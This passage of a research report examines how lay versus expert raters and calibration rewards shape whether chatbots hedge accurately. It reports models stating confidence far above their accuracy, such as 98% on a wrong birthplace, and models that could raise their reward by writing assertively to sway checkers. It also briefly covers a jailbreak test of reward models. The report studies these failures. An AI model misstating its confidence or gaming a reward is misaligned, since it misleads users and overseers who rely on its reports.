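Zhou and colleagues' data suggest a milder preference, with raters choosing plain texts over hedged ones at most about 55% of the time. With $L$ at 0.55 and $X$ still at 0.20, experts would need to supply only 14% of the comparisons. But if lay raters stay at 0.65 and experts choose the confident wording 45% of the time, the threshold rises to 75%. If experts choose it more than half the time even for wrong answers, no mix is enough. That is a real possibility, because Peters and colleagues found no clear difference in how scientists and laypeople reacted to hedges.

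The share of expert comparisons needed also depends on how often the model already sounded confident. If it sounded confident on 80% of its wrong answers, experts would have to supply 41% of the comparisons to bring that down to half.

The way developers combine ratings also affects the model's confidence. Suppose five people, drawn at random from a pool with 20% experts, judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. The confident wording of a wrong answer then wins 61% of the time instead of 56%, and the trained model uses that wording 99% of the time instead of 92%.

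### If the reward model can't spot errors

The example assumes that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, it can't learn that experts like confidence only in right answers, so it learns a single average preference about confidence and applies it to every answer.

If 60% of the answers are right, experts choose the confident wording in 53% of all comparisons (75% of the time when the answer is right and 20% when it is wrong). A model trained only on their ratings would sound confident about 77% of the time, whether its answers were right or wrong. If half the ratings came from laypeople, the figure would be 97%.

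Expert ratings can then change only the total amount of hedging, and they can reduce it. If 90% of the answers are right, experts choose the confident wording 69.5% of the time, more often than lay raters do. Adding experts would therefore make the model sound surer, including on the 10% of answers that are wrong. In this example, adding experts has this effect whenever more than about 82% of the answers are right.

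Real reward models probably fall between these extremes. The two in Leng and colleagues' study usually ranked better answers higher when no confidence scores were attached. Suppose a reward model correctly flags 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 20% of right ones. If 60% of all answers are right, the flagged group contains three right answers for every eight wrong ones, and experts choose the confident wording for 35% of the group. The threshold share of expert ratings for hedging flagged answers then rises from a third to a half. With half the ratings from experts, the model would sound confident on about 60% of its wrong answers, compared with 5% when the reward model flags every error.

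Reward models can also fail to match the preferences of the people whose ratings they were trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with human preferences and found the largest gaps, of more than 50%, for vague answers and for jargon. Vagueness and hedging are different, but a reward model that scores one wrongly could easily score the other wrongly too, whether the raters are lay people or experts.

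The language model must also have some ability to distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones. Otherwise, rewarding it for hedging wrong answers can't teach it which answers to hedge.

### If experts rate only specialist questions

The example also assumes that both groups rate the same questions. A company that pays for doctors' time will probably give them medical questions and leave history questions to lay raters. If what the model learns about hedging on one topic doesn't carry over to the other, it will hedge nearly all its wrong medical answers and almost none of its wrong history answers. The overall share of experts would then poorly predict how confident the model sounds on any one topic.

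There is some reason to expect raters' preferences on one subject to affect a model's answers on another. Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty for hedging with a single change to each reward model, so the models probably treated hedges in much the same way across questions. Such a general response probably doesn't depend on whether a hedge is warranted. Doctors' ratings might therefore make a model hedge more on history questions overall, rather than hedge in the right places. Lay raters' preference for confidence could also make its medical answers more confident.

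Researchers could test whether doctors' preference for calibrated hedging carries over to history questions that only laypeople rated. They would train two models on the same lay ratings of history questions, with laypeople rating the medical questions for one model and doctors rating them for the other. If the model trained on doctors' ratings hedged more of its wrong history answers than the other model did, but no more of its right ones, the preference would have carried over.

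### What pooling hides

Training data usually don't record who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. The rater's expertise and the instructions they followed are both hidden context.

In the illustrative pool with one-third experts, lay raters favour the confident wording of a wrong answer by 65 to 35, while experts favour the hedged wording by 80 to 20. Across the whole pool, raters therefore choose each wording half the time. A reward model trained on these choices would give both wordings the same score, as it would if no rater cared about tone.

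Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their choices train the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly improves its answers for them but badly hurts the students who need the money.

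Suppose a model gives a wrong drug dose. 80 lay raters each consider the confident wording one point better than the hedged wording, and 20 doctors each consider it ten points worse because a patient might take the dose. The hedged wording is better by an average of 1.2 points, but 80% of the raters choose the confident one. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

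They also prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. If $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and $A$ is the set of possible answers, then

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

An answer's Borda count is therefore its average win rate. With only two wordings, the one that most raters prefer comes first, but a third wording can change the result. Suppose 60 lay raters rank a plain statement first, a specific hedge second and a generic disclaimer last, while 40 experts rank the specific hedge first, the disclaimer second and the plain statement last.

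| Wording | Against plain statement | Against specific hedge | Against disclaimer | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Specific hedge | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Generic disclaimer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The specific hedge gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the plain statement. If the developer removed the disclaimers from the data, the plain statement would get the highest reward. So the share of experts needed to make a model hedge depends partly on which wordings the model produced for comparison.

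Raters can also exploit a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If all 60 lay raters pretended to prefer the disclaimer to the specific hedge, the hedge's average would fall to 40% and the plain statement would come first.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues is a useful parallel to mixing lay and expert ratings. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%, close to the average of the other two.

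This shows that a reward model can reflect the mix of ratings it was trained on, which is part of the hypothesis's third claim. But the researchers mixed ratings made under different instructions, not ratings from laypeople and experts. They also didn't measure confidence or train a chatbot on the results.

Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. Combining helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained to 0.53, from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. A developer could look for a similar drop to detect whether raters disagree about confident wording, without knowing which raters were experts.

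The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. In one version, the model preferred harmful answers 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, and was no worse at judging helpfulness. The same approach might penalise confident wrong answers, because experts strongly dislike them. However, it would also give a lot of influence to any small group with strong dislikes, including people who hate hedging.

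### Weights, juries and separate reward models

A developer who knows which raters are experts can count their choices more than once. In the illustrative pool, experts reach the influence of a one-third share when each of their comparisons counts $w$ times, where

$$w = \frac{1-e}{2e}$$

Each expert comparison must count twice if experts supply 20% of the comparisons, and 9.5 times if they supply 5%, which also multiplies the effect of any mistakes the experts make.

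If the developer doesn't know who the experts are, trusting the raters who agree with the majority could make matters worse. In a pool with few experts, most raters choose the confident wording whether the answer is right or wrong. If 60% of answers are right, lay raters make the majority's choice 65% of the time and experts only 53%, so the experts look less reliable.

*REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability during training, without an answer key. It ranked annotators correctly in all its main tests, but its estimates were poor on a dataset with two options per question, where it gave an annotator with a true reliability of 0.9 an estimate of only 0.28. Someone who guesses between two options is right half the time, which presumably makes guessers harder to distinguish from experts. Preference comparisons also usually have two options, so the method may not work well on them.

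Excluding unreliable raters isn't easy either. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear division between good and bad raters, because consistency varied gradually from one person to the next. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) points out that reliability depends on the topic as well as the rater, while the leading methods at the time assumed that all ratings came from the same distribution. Any weights would therefore have to vary by topic too.

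Developers can also choose the mix after collecting the ratings. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a system to predict how each labeller would judge a new example. The developer then chooses the composition of a jury, such as four doctors and eight laypeople. The system repeatedly draws juries with that composition, averages each jury's predicted verdicts and takes the median of those averages. A developer could use one jury for medicine and another for poetry. Doctors could have a large share of the vote even if few of them had rated the data, although predictions of their verdicts would then be less reliable.

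Developers can also train separate reward models on lay and expert ratings and take a weighted average of their scores. On wrong answers in the illustrative example, the lay model scores the confident wording 0.62 higher than the hedge, while the expert model scores the hedge 1.39 higher. The hedge gets the higher combined score once the expert model has about 31% of the weight, barely less than the 33% share that experts need in a single pool. Separating the models therefore doesn't solve much by itself, but it lets developers set the weight directly and change it by topic.

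Software can sometimes find such divisions without labels. *PrefMoE* (2026) splits a reward model into several parts and learns which part to use for each comparison. On a simulated hopping task, one part appeared to reward a stable gait and another forward progress. But the system came to rely on only one part when the training had no term to spread work across them. A reward model could lose the preferences of a minority of expert raters in much the same way.

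Replacing human raters with language models could also hide the division. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how people's judgements would split on tasks that included rating chatbot answers. On the items that divided people most, reasoning models trained on automatically checkable answers beat comparable RLHF models in only 18% of comparisons.

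### Should experts count for more?

None of these methods determines how much weight experts should have. Coyne says this depends on which of three roles the raters play. In the "extension" model, they apply the developers' standards to more cases than the developers have time to judge. In the "evidence" model, they supply information that the developers lack. In the "authority" model, they represent the public and so have a right to help decide how the system behaves.

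How likely an answer is to be wrong is a matter of evidence, as is Coyne's example of whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine. On such questions, developers might even exclude raters who don't know the subject.

Under the authority model, the raters should be a random, representative group, which would contain few doctors. With almost no experts, the illustrative model sounds confident on more than 99% of its wrong answers. The lay raters in the example don't know these answers are wrong. If they would choose the hedge once they knew, their original choices are a poor guide to what they want, which weakens any defense of this result as the public's choice. Giving experts more weight may then serve them better.

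Under that argument, experts have no special say over tone. Coyne treats style mainly as the developers' decision, perhaps informed by what customers like. A doctor may know that a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right but has no special insight into whether patients prefer "probably" or "more likely than not".

Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions, each with suitable raters. For hedging, experts could estimate how likely each claim is to be right, and ordinary readers could say what probability they take each phrase to mean. Developers would then train the model to use phrases that readers take to mean the probability the experts estimated. Raters wouldn't choose between a confident and a hedged answer, so their preference for certainty would be less likely to affect the result. This would still depend on experts estimating probabilities well, and many are overconfident.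 Coyne also leaves open how to settle conflicts between goals, such as when the most accurate phrase irritates readers.

Coyne warns against choosing raters for their independent judgement and then removing those who disagree with the developers. Doing so can waste experts' knowledge. For example, a company that hired doctors and dropped those whose choices didn't match its own labels could lose the ones who objected to confident mistakes.

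### Adapting the wording to the reader

Lay and expert readers may also want different things from an answer, in which case no single mix of raters would suit both. A chatbot could express the same doubt differently to each. It could tell a patient, "I can't rule out pneumonia without an X-ray, so see a doctor today", and tell a doctor which findings would make pneumonia more or less likely.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested a business software assistant adapted to give novices detailed, step-by-step explanations with little jargon and experts shorter, more technical ones. Thirteen people each took two timed tests, one with the adapted assistant and one with the ordinary version. On questions where they used the assistant, average scores rose with the adapted version from 49% to 56% for novices and from 68% to 74% for experts,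 but fell from 56% to 51% for people in between. With only four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The study also didn't vary hedging, so it shows only how such a system might work.

Adapting to readers' tastes is riskier than adapting to their knowledge. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can follow individual preferences, includes user profiles that ask for "humble, tentative responses". A chatbot that followed such profiles might hedge with one person and sound certain to another, even if its answers to both were equally likely to be wrong. To avoid misleading anyone, it would have to give both the same probability and change only the explanation.

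### The move to specialist raters

Some companies have been changing their rater mix. In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who labelled data for its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). In an email quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company told staff that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". xAI said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

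Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported that xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts by March 2026. In June, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company had paused hiring specialists, although its human data team still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

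Specialist work has also become a large business outside the AI companies. Mercor, which recruits doctors and lawyers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). One reason for the demand, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), is that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough to be very useful, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed standards for good work.

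None of this shows that Grok or any other model now hedges better. Many specialists write ideal answers and marking criteria instead of choosing between two answers, so the task has changed as well as the raters. Professionals also don't always work in their own field. The article in 凤凰网 follows a former journalist and content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. For her first Mercor project, she wrote sample questions, ideal answers and marking criteria. For her next, she assessed chatbot conversations, many of them with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who seemed to be practising their English.

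Laypeople may still supply many of the comparisons. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two responses, and presumes that OpenAI uses their choices to train later reward models. If so, a company could replace all its generalist contractors with specialists and still have mostly lay raters. Outsiders can't check this because companies keep their data private. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this secrecy also prevents them from comparing a model's behaviour with the instructions its raters received.

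### Testing the mix directly

Researchers could test the effect of the mix without a company's private data, because MultiPref already has expert and non-expert ratings of the same answers. They could build training sets of equal size from those ratings, with expert shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and train the same starting model on each. They would then compare how sure the models sounded on the same new questions. Several training runs for each mix would help separate the effect of the raters from chance.

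MultiPref's answers differ in content as well as tone, so a cleaner experiment would have both groups rate confident and hedged wordings of the same answers. The results could also show where training goes wrong. If experts rate hedged wordings higher only for wrong answers but the reward model scores them higher for all answers, the reward model hasn't learned to detect errors. If the reward model matches the experts but the trained chatbot still hedges in the wrong places, the chatbot probably can't distinguish its doubtful answers from the rest.

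## Can a model be trained to hedge accurately whoever the raters are?

A developer could avoid depending on raters' taste in tone by scoring a model's confidence against the truth. The model states how likely its answer is to be right, a program checks the answer against a key, and the reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This works well for stated numbers on questions like those in the training data, but much less well on new kinds of question. Human judgement is also still needed to turn the number into words, or when there is no answer key.

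### Scoring confidence against the truth

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known rule is the Brier score, under which the moderate stock adviser scored better than the extreme one in Price and Stone's experiment. It penalizes the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which here is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

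Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The expected losses from stating 0.6 and 1.0 are:

$$\text{stating } 0.6\text{: } 0.6(1-0.6)^2 + 0.4(0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

$$\text{stating } 1.0\text{: } 0.6(1-1)^2 + 0.4(0-1)^2 = 0.40$$

If the chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected loss is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Stating a number too low adds the same loss as stating one too high by the same amount. When $p$ is 0.6, for example, the expected loss is 0.40 whether the model states 0.2 or 1.

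Some reasonable-looking penalties don't have this property. If the developer used the plain gap instead of the squared one, the model would lose 0.48 on average by stating 0.6 but only 0.40 by stating 1.0. It would learn to claim certainty about anything more likely right than wrong.

Rewarding calibration alone causes a different problem, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a point for a correct answer:

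$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states the true probability $p$ that its answer is right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The researchers prove this, and also show that the guarantee fails for the logarithmic score, another common proper rule, which has no upper limit on its penalties. With that rule, the honest 60% answer would earn about -0.07 on average, less than the zero the model could get by deliberately answering wrong.

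### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence needed to answer. They gave a comparison model one point for each right answer and nothing for calibration.

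| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Without it, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Asking the comparison model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

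An error of 0.21 on other datasets is still large. The trained model's confidences in incompatible answers to the same question also sometimes added up to more than 100%.

No rater compared two answers during this training, so the experiment doesn't test any of the three claims in the hypothesis. It shows a way to improve calibration without relying on raters' preferences. But it trains a confidence score that the model writes in a separate field, and a model could learn to report "0.55" there and still write "It's Nouakchott" in its answer without hedging.

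### Turning the number into words

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to express uncertainty in ordinary wording. They sampled ten of the model's answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and sorted the results into five levels of uncertainty. They then fine-tuned the model on sentences that GPT-5 and other large models had written to express each level. They chose this over preference training because they wanted the model to express its own uncertainty, not to learn which tones people prefer.

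On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the calibration error of the model's default wording fell from 44 points to 28, and the wording's score for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the calibration error fell only from 78 points to 76, even though the training questions came from that dataset.

Another approach is to correct the wording after the model has answered. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first estimates how confident an answer would sound to a reader. Suppose readers take a model's usual phrasing to mean 80% confidence, but only 60% of its answers are right. The method learns to correct 80% to 60% from answers known to be right or wrong, looks up phrases that readers take to mean about 60%, and uses an editing model to work one into the answer. Across five open models and three question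 sets, it reduced calibration error by up to 58%.

The "readers" in that method are several language models. They rated how confident each phrase sounded in statements that nobody could verify, and the method uses those ratings to choose which hedge goes into an answer. If "I'd guess" sounds more doubtful to people than the models rated it, the method will choose the wrong phrase.

Researchers who use human readers must still decide which of them to believe. Tao and colleagues rejected surveys from crowdworkers whose ratings of test phrases were far from those of 20 PhD students. They then dropped individual ratings that fell outside the usual range for workers who had followed the instructions. About a quarter of the 50,000 ratings remained. This was probably the right way to remove careless work, but it must also have removed some sincere readers who understand hedges differently.

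### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Some methods aim to match a model's expressed confidence to how consistently it gives the same answer, instead of to whether the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Llama-3.1-8B was asked where Joseph Urban was born. It answered Zara and stated 98% confidence. When the researchers asked again, it named Vienna (the right answer), Budapest, Ljubljana and several other places, and they estimated its real confidence in Zara at 15%.

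Their training works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, with a confidence score after each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence from how well the sampled answers agree.
3. They reward answers whose stated scores match these estimates. Smaller rewards cover correctness, calibration against the truth and format.
4. They ask the model to predict what share of its scores were close to the estimates, and strengthen the training signal if the prediction was good.

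The last step is the "metacognitive" part, meaning that the model judges its own performance. If $F$ is the share of scores within 0.1 of the estimates and $\hat F$ is the model's prediction, the signal for an answer with above-average matching is multiplied by

$$1 + \bigl[1 - (\hat F - F)^2\bigr]$$

A perfect prediction doubles the signal. If the model predicts 90% and the real share is 50%, the multiplier is 1.84.

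The researchers measured how closely stated confidence matched internal confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After training with the metacognitive step, the average score over ten datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. With the same rewards but no metacognitive step, Llama scored 0.77 and Qwen 0.51. A second model then replaced the numerical confidence statements with hedges from a scale based on human ratings, which hardly changed the results.

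Three graduate students who worked with language models judged the final wording. In each of 120 cases, they compared three answers from the new method with three from an earlier one and chose the set whose hedges were more varied, natural, helpful and suited to the reader. They preferred the new method in 95% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, with ties counting as half. The earlier method was a weak baseline, since it produced sentences such as "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me."

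These raters had instructions to ignore correctness in their verdicts, so they judged how well the hedges read, not whether the doubt was warranted. Their expertise was in language models rather than the subjects of the questions, so their verdicts are little evidence of what the expert raters in the hypothesis would prefer. The ratings were used only to evaluate the method, not in training.

Consistency is easy to measure without an answer key, but a model can be consistently wrong. If it repeats the same popular misconception in all its sampled answers, a reward for matching its own consistency will teach it to state the misconception firmly. The smaller rewards for correctness discourage this, but they require an answer key.

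### When nobody has an answer key

Damani and colleagues could check HotpotQA answers by matching text, but that method can't check advice on whether to change careers, or a judgment about which of two treatments works better when the trials conflict. Even when an answer can be checked in principle, a company may need a person to check it.

A proper scoring rule then trains the model to predict the checker's verdict. Suppose the model's answers are right 60% of the time, and checkers accept 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They approve 73% of all answers, so the model learns to state 73% confidence. If they instead accept only 10% of wrong answers, they approve 61% of all answers, and the model's stated confidence is almost correct.

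So the checkers' expertise still affects the model's confidence, but in a different way than the hypothesis proposes. Experts would help because they catch errors, even if they like hedges no more than anyone else does. A developer can more safely rely on experts to catch errors than to reward well-placed hedges.

The checkers should also not see how much confidence the answer expresses. If an assured tone makes them accept more mistakes, the model can raise its reward by writing more assertively and stating higher confidence to match.

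### Rubrics and written rules

Developers can also turn expert-written rubrics like HealthBench's into rewards for answers that no program can check. A grader, often another language model, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria add up to the reward.

A criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" is a poor reward, because a model can earn the points by hedging every answer. A criterion written for one case works better. If a doctor writes "explains that only an X-ray can rule out pneumonia", the doctor has already decided that the doubt is warranted, and the grader only has to check whether the answer includes that explanation. But the reward then also reflects the doctor's own overconfidence, with no other raters to average it out.

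Developers also publish rules on how their models should hedge. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should be calibrated and open about how confident they are.

A ranking like OpenAI's doesn't determine when a model should hedge. To train on it, or to turn it into instructions for raters, someone has to put a value on each outcome. Let $a$ and $b$ be the points for a plain and a hedged right answer, and $d$ and $c$ the points for a plain and a hedged wrong one. Hedging then pays whenever the chance of being right is below

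$$p^* = \frac{c-d}{(a-b)+(c-d)}$$

| Plain, right | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Plain, wrong | Hedge below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | -2 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | -7 | 90% |

All three rows put these four outcomes in the same order. In the first row, a model that is 60% sure should answer plainly, while in the last, even a model that is 85% sure should hedge. The right row depends on how much harm a confident mistake does, which is likely greater for a drug dose than for a pub quiz. Raters who compare two answers choose a row implicitly and inconsistently. A rubric makes the choice explicit, but the person writing it may never have thought about it in these terms.

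### AI judges also mark down hedges

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't get rid of the preference for a confident tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges of factual answers. The researchers added hedges or boosters to the answers without changing their content, and gave the judges a reference answer to compare them with. These are GPT-4o's verdicts on answers that GPT-4 had written:

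| | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that GPT-4o accepted | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Hedging made the judge less likely to accept an answer, by 19 percentage points when the answer was right and 6.5 when it was wrong. The judge was given the right answer, so the penalty can't be due to the judge not knowing it. A model trained on these verdicts would get more reward by never hedging, however unsure it was.

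When right answers contained a hedge, Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, and its rate rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

The penalty can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won 22.8% of the time.

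Nine people also did the factual task with reference answers, three for each wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. With only 100 questions per wording, the test could have missed a small effect, but not one close to the size of GPT-4o's. The result fits the adviser experiments, where confidence lost its advantage once people learned whether the advice was right. But it doesn't show that these people had no preference about tone, because the researchers asked them only whether the answers were correct.

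Newer LLM judges still seem to penalise hedging, at least when they review scientific papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in more and less confident language, then had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open models review the results. The reviewers consistently favoured the more confident versions.

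This probably reflects a penalty for hedges more than a reward for boosters. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, up from 1.5 in the originals, while the confident versions had only 3.2 boosters, up from 1.9.

Some of the penalty may be fair. In one example, hedging changed "while preserving" the content to "while seeking to preserve" it, and a reader could reasonably think less of a method that might not preserve the content. In the researchers' automatic check, the hedged versions also matched the originals slightly less well than the confident ones did. Even so, a developer who used these models to rank answers would have good reason to test them first on hedged and plain copies of the same answers. The penalty may be a different size in ordinary preference training, because judging a short answer is quite different from reviewing a whole paper.

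### How well recent models match words to confidence

To hedge accurately, a model needs some idea of how likely it is to be right and has to know which words express that probability. Tests from 2026 suggest that the best models are good at choosing the words.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of probability estimates, presented as another system's predictions of a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A score from 0 to 1 measures whether phrases for greater likelihood go with higher probabilities, and it falls if a model leaves some phrases unused.

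GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase when it saw the same estimates again, and its phrases were on average within about 8 percentage points of the probabilities experts attach to them.

The models did far worse when they had to describe how uncertain the prediction itself was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models the correct summary figures didn't help, so arithmetic errors weren't the cause. The models mostly chose phrases from the middle of the scale, such as "somewhat certain".

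That choice may be more sensible than the score implies. For an event with a chance near 50%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in the least certain predictions and under 2 in the most certain ones. Few people would call a prediction "completely uncertain" because it might be off by 7 points. A model that used only two of the seven phrases, in perfect order, would score between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on how the researchers penalized unused phrases.

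In that test the models received the probabilities. The match is looser when a model has to judge its own answers. On the scale Liu and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help. After training, the two small models scored 0.82 and 0.83 when expressing their uncertainty in words, though they were right much less often than the large ones. This suggests that training could make large models considerably better at this.

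Question difficulty also affects what a model's hedges mean. Liu and Cohan compared the average internal confidence behind each marker with the model's accuracy on each set of questions. For GPT-5 the correlation was 0.63, so the same phrase tended to go with more confidence on easy sets than on hard ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.07. But the order of Gemini's markers was less consistent across sets, with a rank correlation of 0.32 compared with GPT-5's 0.83. A user who learned what "probably" meant from GPT-5's answers about geography could misread it in answers about medicine.

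More reasoning before answering may help models hedge accurately. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's wording on SimpleQA was better calibrated when the model reasoned first. All these models are older than the best ones now available, which may do better.

The result also depends on how the test defines certainty. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues got 0.37 for GPT-5.4 when they defined it by the notional sample size behind a prediction, and 0.57 for the same responses when they defined it by the spread of the estimates. A developer who trained a model on either score would teach it one research group's idea of what "somewhat uncertain" means. Scoring confidence against the truth can remove raters' preference for a confident tone from training, but it leaves a much smaller group of researchers and developers to decide what the words mean and how heavily to penalize a confident mistake.
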